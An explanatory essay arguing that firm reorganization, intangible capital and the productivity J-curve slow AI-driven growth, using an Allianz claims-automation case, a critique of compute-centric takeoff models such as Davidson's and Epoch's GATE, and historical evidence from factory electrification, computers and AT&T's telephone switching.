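# Intangible capital, firm reorganization and the productivity J-curve as limits on the speed of AI-driven growth

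## From a task AI can do to a task AI does

A new technology seldom raises a country's output as soon as it works. Firms first have to reorganize their work around it, train people to use it and decide who is responsible for the results. Much of what they build in doing so never appears on a balance sheet. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity. AI may take as long or much less time, and forecasts of AI-driven growth depend heavily on which. Many of the best-known forecasts start from computing power and include little delay between when AI can do a task and when it does it.

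### A claims office

Insurance claims for spoiled food in Australia are a small example. When a storm cuts the power and the food in people's refrigerators spoils, their home contents insurance usually pays for it. These claims are easy to decide. Someone has to check that the policy covers spoiled food, that there was a storm and that nothing points to fraud, then work out how much to pay. Even so, a claim could take the insurer Allianz four days or more, because after a storm its claims staff concentrated on more complicated losses. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes how the company changed this. Since July 2025, seven AI agents (programs that plan and carry out steps of work on their own) have processed food claims of up to 500 Australian dollars. One agent plans the work and another looks after data security. The others check the cover, look up the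 weather, screen for fraud, work out the payment and write a summary for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay.

The agents need less than five minutes, but handling the whole claim takes hours or a day, so nearly all of the remaining wait is outside the AI's part of the work.

Spoiled food is an easy case, and Allianz chose it for that reason. AI has been less dependable on harder files. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, gave six AI models complete synthetic claim files for car, property and health insurance. The models were right about whether to pay in 74 to 80 percent of cases, while claims experts who worked through a sample were right in about 97 percent. The six did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But even if an office handled only small, clear-cut claims and a current model could decide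 them as well as the staff do, a good deal would still have to change before the model decided them.

The AI first needs access to the files. Policies, past claims and payment records may sit in separate systems, and they hold private information that an insurer cannot simply send to another company's servers. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) point to privacy and regulation as obstacles to using language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in insurance. They took a small model that anyone can download, ran it on the company's own machines and trained it further on past warranty claims. This kept the data in-house but required a training project before the model could help with any new claims.

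The process has to change as well. A human handler can read a file from start to finish and settle each point along the way. Allianz divided this work among its agents and added the summary so that a person could check the result. Mo and colleagues made a narrower change. Their model reads the customer's complaint and its cause and proposes a repair, which helps the adjuster approve the claim faster. BCG's *The AI First Property and Casualty Insurer* argues that AI brings little if an insurer adds it to a process designed for people, and that insurers must redesign claims work itself. BCG is a consultancy that sells help with such redesigns, but the Allianz case fits its view.

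If an AI model wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer has to be able to say who made the decision and why. Allianz deals with this by leaving every payout decision to a claims professional. Florida's legislature considered a bill that would have required something similar. An analysis on the Florida Senate's website explains that only a person with legal authority to adjust or deny claims could have decided to refuse or reduce one. The bill died in committee on March 13, 2026, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that regulators in twelve American states are testing a tool for assessing how insurers use AI. An insurer that designs its process today must therefore guess at some of the rules it will have to meet.

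Staff roles also change, in ways that can benefit some employees and hurt others. A handler who used to decide claims and do routine checks now reviews summaries, which takes a different skill. Allianz expects its claims processors to spend the time saved on complex or emotionally difficult cases. But its travel insurance and assistance subsidiary, Allianz Partners, plans to cut as many as 1,800 jobs as it adopts AI, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). Retraining staff and negotiating job losses both take time.

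Contracts come last in this list but may delay everything else. The American insurer Travelers uses an AI assistant it built on OpenAI's models to take calls from customers with damaged cars, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). Such an arrangement needs terms for customer data, outages and what happens when the supplier replaces the model. An insurer that pays an outside firm for each claim the firm handles will also have to renegotiate that agreement or wait for it to expire.

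Allianz went live in under 100 days, with the scope deliberately limited to a single type of claim with a low maximum value. The company was then exploring the same approach for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage. It can adapt the agents for these, but the coverage rules, the evidence and in some countries the regulator will be different.

### Automatable and automated

A task is *automatable* when AI could readily do it, and *automated* when AI routinely does it in production. By a common definition, AI can readily do a task if using it there would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and rearranging workflows. This definition comes from Davidson (2023), *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a forecast for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

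A good demonstration alone does not meet this standard. A model may decide claims well, but the task is not yet automatable if the model costs more per claim than the handler, or if the insurer would first have to spend three years replacing its policy system. The definition therefore already includes up to a year of reorganization, and anyone who adds a separate delay for reorganization must avoid counting that year twice.

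Allianz Australia has automated the checks on spoiled-food claims but reserves the payout decision for people. Another insurer with the same claims but no such system still has its staff do the checks by hand, even though they could be automated.

Economists call it *partial automation* when AI does some tasks of a job or process and people do the rest. The gain to the whole job can then be much smaller than the gain on the tasks AI does. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (a review that runs to March 2026), gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for colleagues to review it and go to meetings. How much of a job counts as automatable also depends on how finely the work is divided. In *InsClaimBench*, the best model judged about 95 percent of individual rules correctly but got every rule right in only 37 percent of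 claims. Far more of this work would therefore count as automatable if each rule check were treated as a task than if each whole claim were.

The *deployment lag* is the time between a task becoming automatable and being automated across the economy. Allianz's hundred days cover one project at one firm. The lag also includes the time before other firms start, which may be much longer than the project, and the time slow or unwilling firms take to follow.

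Two further terms apply the same distinction to the economy as a whole. Davidson measures the *capabilities takeoff* from when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to when it could readily do 100 percent. He measures the *impact takeoff* from when firms have deployed AI in 20 percent of economic tasks to when they have deployed it in more than 95 percent. In 2023 he guessed that the capabilities takeoff would take about three years and the impact takeoff about ten, assuming that AI systems pursue the aims people give them. He was not confident of either figure.

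The impact takeoff can start late without taking longer. If every task is automated exactly five years after it becomes automatable, the impact takeoff begins five years late but runs just as fast as the capabilities takeoff did. It lasts longer only if the lag is longer for tasks that become automatable later, for instance because they carry more legal risk. If AI helps firms to reorganize, the lag might be shorter for later tasks, and the impact takeoff would then be shorter than the capabilities takeoff.

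### What firms build along the way

AI is a strong candidate for a *general-purpose technology*. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) uses the term for widely used technologies that keep improving and make further inventions possible in the industries that adopt them. Steam and electricity are standard examples. An excavator mainly digs, whereas electricity lit factories, then drove their motors, and eventually ran refrigerators in homes.

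Economists judge whether such a technology has been worthwhile by looking at productivity, which they measure in more than one way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* explains this with three companies that dig trenches. Alice's ten employees dig a mile a day with hand tools. Bob's two employees dig the same distance with an excavator. Bob's output per worker is five times Alice's, but his excavator costs as much as eight more employees would, so both companies use the same total input to dig the same length of trench. Carlos also has two employees and an excavator, but his company digs a mile and a half a day.

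*Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is output relative to the combined input of measured labor and capital. Alice and Bob have the same TFP, and Carlos's is 50% higher. It is hard to identify what Carlos does better. Perhaps he is better at scheduling the work or training his people on the machine. Statisticians haven't counted these things as inputs, so their effect shows up in TFP.

As with the excavator, however, the company pays for a good schedule and a trained crew at one time and benefits for years afterward. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' Office of Productivity and Technology uses this feature, among others, to distinguish capital from other inputs. *Intangible capital* means lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, work processes, training and business methods. The Bureau includes some of it in its capital figures, namely software, research and development,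 and artistic originals. But the standard statistics mostly leave out what firms spend on reorganizing and learning, as Imas notes in summarizing work by the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson.

A firm's *organization capital* is the part of its intangible capital that lies in how it arranges and carries out its work. In the claims office, it includes the rules for which claims go to the agents or to a specialist, and the routine for handling a summary that looks wrong. A competitor that licensed the same AI model would still have to work out these rules and routines for its own policies and staff. Some organization capital may be *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot fully state. For example, an experienced handler may sense that a repair bill is too high without being able to explain why.

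Economists call spending on the processes, skills and equipment that a new technology needs before it becomes productive *complementary investment*. Carlos had to teach his people to operate the excavator and buy a trailer to move it. The claims office has to connect the new system to the policy records and train the reviewers. An *adjustment cost* is output or money that a firm loses because it is changing how it works, beyond the price of what it buys. If the best handlers spend a month testing the new system while the queue of claims grows, the delay to those claims is an adjustment cost.

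During that month the office settles fewer claims with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls. Later the office uses what it has built, and measured productivity rises. This fall and rise is called the *productivity J-curve*, after its shape on a graph.

### The question

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a camp of "the alarmed", who believe that AI systems will soon be able to do the full range of white-collar tasks. If they are right, and AI becomes able to do most work within a few years, would output then take months, years or decades to rise?

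Neither Allianz's hundred days nor the decades that factories took to electrify is a safe guide to how long it will take for AI to do most of the work it can do. Allianz picked an easy task and kept people in charge of the decision, and the factory owners who rebuilt their plants around electric motors had no AI to help them. The length of this delay determines what growth rates governments, firms and investors should expect after AI becomes capable of most work, and how long society has to adapt before AI is doing most of that work.

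## What compute-centric takeoff models assume about deployment

Forecasts of AI-driven growth that include little or no deployment lag usually come from *compute-centric models*. These models predict what AI will be able to do, mainly from computing power and better algorithms, and then use that to predict automation and growth. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, are two that cover every step from computer chips to world economic output.

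### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy starts with the largest training run, the computation used to make the most powerful AI system of its day. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so Davidson uses *effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. For example, one operation with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms. Effective compute grows when algorithms improve, chips become cheaper or someone spends more on the training run.

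Davidson then estimated what share of cognitive tasks AI could do with a given amount of effective compute. His best guess was that AI able to do all of them would take 10³⁶ operations to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20 percent of them would take a ten-thousandth as many. He interpolated between these points to estimate the share for training runs in that range. The evidence for the size of the gap is thin, and includes the relation between brain size and IQ and how much better the language model GPT-3 was than GPT-2. Davidson thought anything from a tenfold to a hundred-million-fold gap was plausible.

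*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* feeds the share of tasks into three *production functions*, formulas that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three have a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES), so a single number determines how far doing more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. With the number Davidson uses, it can do so only in part. For example, an insurer that checks policies in seconds gains little if customers still wait weeks for someone to approve the payment.

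Davidson explains the effect on output with a simplified economy that has no machinery. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. The people who used to do them move to the other half, which now has twice as many people per task. If AI gets as much done per task as people do, total output doubles. AI may do far more, because firms can run many copies of it, but the tasks left to people then limit total output. Even unlimited AI labor on its half of the tasks would raise output only eightfold.

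| Share of tasks AI does | Rise in output if AI matches people's output per task | Rise in output with unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

If AI does a share *x* of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most 1/(1 − *x*)³. The exponent in the upper bound is 1 − 1/ρ, where ρ is the substitution parameter, and it equals 3 at Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5. The full model also includes tasks that only machines and equipment can do, which lowers these gains. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise GDP only about sixfold if the economy had no more capital than before.

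Some of the extra output pays for larger training runs. AI also does part of the research on chips and algorithms, so both improve faster. Effective compute rises, AI can do more tasks, and the cycle repeats. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" when AI could readily automate about 6 percent of tasks. From then on, the largest training run's share of the world's chips roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

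### When an automatable task starts to add to output

At each step of the simulation, the model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and uses it to determine the share of tasks that AI can do. The production functions then treat AI as doing all of those tasks, as long as there is enough computing power to run it. Davidson found that the computing power needed to run AI was rarely a constraint.

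Suppose a new training run is just large enough for AI to check whether an insurance policy covers a loss. In the same time step, the simulation assigns this check to AI at every insurer in the world, moves the staff who did it to other work, and raises world output. It leaves out even the year of preparation that Davidson's definition of an automatable task allows.

Davidson's slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* list "no lag between developing and deploying AI" among the model's limitations, and he adds in the report that displaced workers in the model change tasks without delay. The model does include a delay between designing a better chip and producing it, because manufacturers may have to upgrade their plants or build new ones, but it has no such delay for the firms that use the chips.

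Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. In the median run, AI went from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them in 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. These figures date from early 2023, and computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. With newer data, the Full Takeoff Model predicts AI that can do all cognitive tasks in the late 2020s or early 2030s, instead of 2040. The takeoff would probably be shorter too, since the median fell to 1.7 years when Davidson assumed that such AI needed far less computation to train.

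### GATE

GATE follows the same chain, but an imaginary planner runs the world economy and tries to give households the most valuable stream of consumption over time. The planner decides how much output to consume, how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital, and how to divide computing power between training new AI and running existing AI.

The share of tasks AI can do stays flat until effective compute reaches a threshold, and then rises in proportion to its logarithm. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase lets AI do another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. Output is

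*Y* = *A* × *T*^(1−α−μ) × *K*^α × *F*^μ

Here *K* is physical capital, *F* is land and natural resources, and *T* combines all labor tasks using a CES formula like Davidson's. The exponents set how much each input matters. *A* is total factor productivity, which Epoch holds constant.

In *GATE*, the output of a task equals the number of people working on it plus the number of "digital workers". A digital worker is enough computing power to do one person's work on that task. The number of digital workers must be zero on any task that AI cannot yet do. Once AI can do a task, the planner can assign digital workers to it immediately, and does so unless the computing power would be worth more elsewhere.

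Epoch's model does make rapid investment more expensive. Each additional chip costs more if the planner expands the chip stock faster, partly because a chip plant takes around two years to build. Physical capital has a similar *adjustment cost*, which rises with the square of the pace. If adding 10 percent to the capital stock in a year costs an extra billion dollars, adding 20 percent costs an extra four billion.

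The user can choose between two extreme assumptions about displaced workers. By default, they move at once to tasks AI cannot do. In the alternative, they can only ever do the task they started with. If AI took over a claims handler's checks, the handler would either start on complex claims the same day or never do any other work. The second setting makes the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck, so automation adds less to output, but it does not change how early AI starts on each task.

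GATE does not model individual firms, the reorganization of their work, or the intangible assets they build when they reorganize. It does include algorithms and trained AI models, which are intangible assets, but these belong to the development of AI. For example, its equations leave out an insurer's rules for which claims go to a specialist, and the output the insurer loses while its best handlers test a new system.

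Neither of the model's two optional parts accounts for slow reorganization. One lowers the return on hardware and software research, since inventors capture only some of the benefit. The other makes the planner uncertain about how far additional computing power will extend automation. A user could imitate slow reorganization by raising the adjustment cost on physical capital, but this would slow the building of factories and still let AI start on every new task at once. Raising the compute each task requires would come closer. However, the delay would then shrink whenever chips became cheaper, even though cheaper chips do not make an insurer redesign its claims process faster.

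Epoch's long list of limitations includes some obstacles to deployment. Workers need time to retrain and look for jobs. Regulation could keep AI out of certain occupations, such as judge, and competition could lead AI companies to release their systems earlier or later than the planner would. The list omits intangible capital and reorganization within the firms that use AI.

The missing lag also affects the starting point of both models. Epoch sets the initial share of automated tasks so that the model's spending on computing matches actual spending. Davidson reasoned similarly that an AI market of 10 to 100 billion dollars a year meant AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. These inferences work only if firms already use AI nearly everywhere it would be profitable. If firms are slow to adopt it, spending could be low even if AI can already do a good deal more.

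### Models since late 2025

The question does not arise in some later models because they leave out most of the economy. The AI Futures Project forecasts how far AI can automate software research at a leading AI company, but does not model the automation of chip production or the wider economy. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks automating these could speed up AI progress, even though it would take longer to get going. This is partly why he raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within three years of fully automated coding, from 43 to 60 percent.

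Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reduced that model from 33 parameters to eight in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In Kwa's version, the share of AI research that AI automates depends only on the effective compute available at that moment, so there is no lag inside the laboratory either.

*The AI industrial explosion part 2*, a 2026 model on the forum LessWrong, assumes that investors build a separate sector in which robots make more robots and factories. The sector reinvests all its output until it dominates the economy, so growth in the model does not have to wait for existing firms, such as insurers and carmakers, to reorganize.

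Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has published a calculator for growth after transformative AI. In its *Catchup growth technical note*, firms automate a task once machines can do it more cheaply than people, and a single number sets how long the transition takes in the leading economy. The accompanying post, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, adds a lag in years, but this lag applies to poorer countries that adopt AI after the leader.

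Economists have been more willing to separate what AI can do from what firms do with it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of financial risks from rapid AI adoption, assumes that firms adopt AI for automatable tasks gradually, along an S-shaped curve, because of integration work, quality checks and liability. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also treat diffusion as a separate input. For example, AI may be able to review contracts while firms still have people review many of them. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Both models take the pace of adoption as given, so they can show the effects of slow adoption but cannot explain why it would be slow.

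Jones and Tonetti (2026) calibrate their model to what automation contributed to American growth over the past 70 years, so the model should partly reflect how slowly firms adopted earlier machines.

### Why the modelers left the lag out

Davidson defined takeoff by the share of tasks that AI could readily do. He considered defining it by economic growth, for example as the time annual growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 percent, but bottlenecks might keep GDP from following even explosive improvement in AI. He therefore estimated the impact takeoff separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also treats the speed of AI progress and the speed of its economic impact as separate questions. It points out that AI could advance rapidly inside laboratories with no immediate effect on the economy, and that outsiders might then see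 little of the progress.

Davidson also expected shorter lags in the industries that matter most for further progress. AI research and chip production do not deal directly with the public, so they face fewer regulations and less distrust from customers. However, this argument does not cover reorganization. A chip manufacturer still has to redesign its processes, train its engineers and work out when to rely on the AI. AI laboratories may have less to change, since their staff build the tools they use.

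Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes the emphasis on research. Most of a researcher's work requires more than reasoning, such as acting independently and keeping track of a lot of context. The essay argues that by the time AI could do the entire job, it could also do most other jobs, where it would create much more value than in research. If this is right, most of the economic gain would depend on deployment outside laboratories, even if laboratories adopted AI promptly.

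In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson uses the difficulty of reorganization as an argument for a fast capabilities takeoff. Firms usually need decades to restructure their work so that a machine can do part of a job. AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks in an office may therefore be of little use there at first, because people with the full context do all the tasks together. Those tasks do not count as automatable until AI can take them over with little restructuring, and by then it may be close to doing the whole job. The 20 percent mark therefore comes later and closer to the 100 percent mark, which shortens the capabilities takeoff without bringing the economic gains any sooner.

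Epoch simplified its model for more practical reasons. By assuming that a single planner allocates the economy's resources, it avoided having to guess how markets for AI will work and got a low-friction benchmark that a computer could solve.

### What a lag would change

The effective compute AI needs to learn a task does not depend on whether anyone then uses it for that task. The length of the capabilities takeoff does depend on deployment, mostly in AI research and chip production. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, the takeoff lasted about 12 years when AI automated nothing and about 5 when it automated each task as soon as it could. Takeoff could therefore still last about 5 years if insurers took decades to use AI, as long as laboratories and chip manufacturers used it promptly. Delays at those laboratories and manufacturers would move the figure toward 12. Davidson expected takeoff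 to take only about 30 percent longer than in the model because of such lags and the work of gathering data.

Davidson's treatment of funding is weaker because it does not specify whether AI companies would pay for larger training runs from revenue or with money from investors impressed by demonstrations. Slow deployment would directly reduce revenue, but investors might keep paying for some time.

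A deployment lag would affect the growth forecasts most. In Davidson's median result, the world economy is doubling every 0.7 years by the last year before AI can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson notes that the model's lack of deployment lags strongly suggests such growth rates are too high. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports growth of 2 to 20 times the historical average of about 3 percent a year during the period of automation, and the same problem applies to that forecast. Epoch advises against reading such results as precise predictions, and its documentation calls them conditional forecasts.

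In GATE, a deployment lag would also slow the growth of AI's capabilities. The planner pays for chips and research out of current output, and it invests early because it expects large gains from automation later. With the default settings, it immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly 20 trillion dollars a year, into developing AI. Epoch calls this unrealistic and blames the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. If the planner also had to wait years for firms to reorganize, it would have less reason to invest so much so soon.

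## How long electricity and computers took to raise productivity

Economic history offers evidence of the deployment lag that the compute-centric models leave out. The best-known comparison comes from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), published when economists could not understand why computers had done so little for productivity. David pointed out that the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, had also taken a long time to raise productivity. Electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about four decades after the first central power stations opened, and the large gain in productivity came only then.

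### Three ways to drive a factory

In a factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove all the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). It turned *line shafts*, long metal rods that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and when one broke, a whole room stopped work.

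Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Most began by replacing the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement ran 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could draw its power from a dam upriver, but the work inside stayed the same.

*Group drive*, which spread in the 1890s, used one motor to turn a short shaft for each group of machines. A department could then start and stop its machines independently, and builders could point the shafts in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, and long line shafts could hardly have reached them. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so this saving mattered much less than the new layout.

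*Unit drive* gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Managers could place machines in the order the work required and run cranes through the space where the belts had been. The United States Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, told a technical society that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so he was probably citing some of the better results.

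Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) has firmer evidence, from reports that North Carolina's factories made to the state. Damron followed 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926 and compared changes in the mills that electrified with changes in those that did not. Electrification raised output per worker by 10 percent and TFP by 9 percent. The electrified mills also installed more power and more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain. They did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth. Damron concludes that the gain came mainly from rearranging the machines, although the reports do not describe any mill's layout.

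Mills that ran entirely on electricity also produced more per worker than mills that kept some steam or water power, and the partly electrified mills gained much less. This fits the view that old equipment hindered a better layout. The comparison is weaker than the main one because it does not follow the same mills over time, and the best-run mills may have been the ones that electrified fully.

### Why the gain came in the 1920s

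According to Devine's figures, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, so the cause was probably common to most factories.

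For much of this time the technology was not ready. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. A simpler, cheaper alternating-current motor went on sale in 1892, but users could not easily vary its speed. Toolmakers still designed their machines for belts, and as late as 1928 a textbook described only a "trend" toward building the motor into the tool. Unit drive was also expensive, because each motor had to be strong enough for the heaviest load on its machine. Together, the individual motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same machines as a group.

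Getting electricity was another obstacle. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, and many small firms could not afford a generating plant. David and Wright say electrification gained real momentum after 1914–17, when the price of electricity from utilities fell substantially. By 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent of motor capacity. Location also mattered before the grid spread. Damron finds that North Carolina factories within 30 kilometers of a hydropower plant were more likely to be electrified than those over 70 kilometers away, while factories in between were no more likely to be electrified than the distant ones.

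David and Wright attribute slow adoption mainly to old factories that still worked. An owner with a usable building fitted with line shafts would have had to scrap it to get the full benefit of unit drive, which was rarely profitable. Devine likewise found that utilities sold their services more easily to firms building new plants. One shoe factory in Maine was still using electric motors to turn its line shafts in 1962.

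Japan had less old plant to scrap. According to Ryoshin Minami's history, which David and Wright draw on, many of Japan's small weaving workshops went straight from hand looms to looms with electric motors, and by 1930 its factories had moved to electric power more completely than American ones. Japanese firms could also buy motors that others had spent decades improving. Because Japan had both advantages, its experience doesn't show how much each mattered, but it does suggest that reorganization alone need not take forty years.

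Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the American delay, but the dates allow a rough division. Until about 1900 the main problem was the motors and machine tools, and until about 1917 the shortage of cheap power was also a serious one. Only after that did firms have suitable motors, cheap electricity and, in the 1920s, plenty of investment in new buildings. They took roughly another decade to rebuild their factories around electric power. Engineers had been learning from group drive since the 1890s, so that decade may understate how long reorganization took.

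### Doubts about the electricity story

Ristuccia and Solomou (2010), in *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth*, question whether productivity followed this path. They compared electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and separated the long-run trend in output per worker from swings of about 20 years. They did not find an early slowdown that they could attribute to electrification in any of the five countries. In the United States, the trend began to accelerate in about 1909, and they consider most of the gain of the 1920s cyclical. Electricity use per worker grew similarly in the European countries, but Britain's productivity gains came mainly in the 1930s, France's came in the 1920s, and Germany had none.

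If they are right, the benefit reached American factories after about 25 years instead of nearly 40. Their method may understate the productivity gains of the 1920s, though, because with only about 60 years of American data it is hard to distinguish a lasting jump that took one decade from the upward half of a 20-year swing. The differences between countries weaken the analogy more, because they mean that a country's electricity use alone does not predict when its productivity will rise.

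The American boom had other causes. David and Wright stress that mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the immigration laws that followed. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade before, which gave firms a strong reason to save labor and keep reliable workers. In Damron's summary, studies that divide growth among its sources credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of the rise in manufacturing TFP from 1919 to 1929.

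The gain in the cotton mills Damron studied would explain much less of the growth in manufacturing TFP, which rose by 76 percent in the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in that decade. If each factory that switched gained 9 percent, as these mills did, switching would have added only a little over 2 percent to manufacturing TFP. Much of the remainder may have come from new factories designed for unit drive, and from electrified factories that gave up group drive, but we can't estimate how much from cotton mills.

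Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, estimate that four clusters of great inventions, including electricity, produced just under 40 percent of TFP growth across the American private economy between 1899 and 1941. They reject the idea that spillovers from electricity to other industries drove the rest. In their view, the United States did well mainly because its economy let efficient firms displace inefficient ones and put many kinds of new technology to good use.

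### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth had slowed since the early 1970s while firms bought more and more computers. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers the J-curve as one explanation.

Computers were slow to raise productivity partly because businesses at first had few of them. In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel calculated that computing equipment made up only about 2 percent of American business capital. Even if computers earned a far better return than other equipment, such a small stock could not have added much to national output. Part of the delay was therefore the time it took for computers to become cheap enough for firms to buy in large numbers.

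Growth in American output per hour, which had been about 1.5 percent a year, accelerated in about 1995. Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) puts it at 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015. Oliner and Sichel's *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) attributes about two-thirds of the initial acceleration to the use of information technology and the production of computers. The contribution from production did not depend on customers reorganizing, because it came from chipmakers and computer manufacturers making much better machines for the same money.

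Firm-level evidence gives a better idea of how long reorganization took. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that bought more computers gained about as much output as the cost of the machines would predict. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. They argue that firms needed those years to reorganize and make other complementary investments.

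Measurement error could account for some of this pattern. Records of computer purchases are imprecise, and the errors distort a one-year comparison more than a seven-year one. Still, five to seven years is probably the best estimate here of the lag within a firm, since it covers only the time after the firm bought its computers.

The productivity boom ended before the financial crisis of 2008. John Fernald's *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2015) traces the slowdown to industries that made information technology or used it heavily. Fernald regards it as a return to normal after nearly a decade of exceptional gains. A warehouse that reorganizes around a computerized stock system keeps the higher output, but it can make that improvement only once. Productivity growth then slows unless the technology gives firms new opportunities to reorganize.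 If AI keeps improving, it might provide them for longer than computers did.

### Cotton mills and telephone exchanges

People in France spun cotton by hand at home before machine spinning arrived, so there were no old factories to replace. For *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (2024), Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer collected records of individual plants from French archives for two periods, around 1800 and around 1840. They compared cotton spinning with papermaking and metalworking, where new technology also arrived but workers already came to a common workplace.

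Around 1800, cotton mill owners were still working out how to lay out the building, bring power to the machines and coordinate dozens of workers. Some did this far better than others using the same kind of machinery. By 1840 the industry's productivity had risen strongly, mostly because the worst mills had disappeared. In papermaking and metalworking, productivity gains were spread more evenly across plants.

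The authors conclude that the industry learned by trial and error, and that new mills copied what had worked. If so, much of the reorganization happened as new firms replaced old ones. An owner who had built a bad mill often could not turn it into a good one and went out of business. Replacing a firm takes longer than teaching an existing one a better method, because someone has to raise the money for the new firm. The evidence has limits, because spinning machines also improved over these decades and the Napoleonic Wars disrupted the cotton trade. The records also cover only two periods, so they don't show when between them most of the learning took place.

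AT&T ran most of the telephone network in the United States, so it could not leave automation to new firms. Its operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. Automatic switches could do this work by 1892, when another company opened the first exchange to use them in La Porte, Indiana. AT&T did not begin its own large-scale conversion until 1919, and it closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

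In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024), a history based on AT&T's records, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross explain the company's delay in replacing operators with automatic switches. AT&T had built nearly everything else around the switchboard. Without operators, customers needed telephones with dials and had to learn to use them. The company also had to change how it numbered lines and how it recorded calls for billing. AT&T could start only after it had adapted its system and the new switches to each other.

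After 1919, cost became more important. Connecting calls by hand grew harder as a city gained subscribers, so automatic switching paid off in large cities long before it did in small towns. AT&T converted more than half of its network between 1920 and 1940, and reached smaller places as the equipment improved and telephone traffic there grew. The 27 years before AT&T began converting therefore included a good deal of reorganization as well as engineering, while much of the next 59 years was spent waiting for automation to become worthwhile. AT&T was a near-monopoly, and a company with more competitors might have moved faster.

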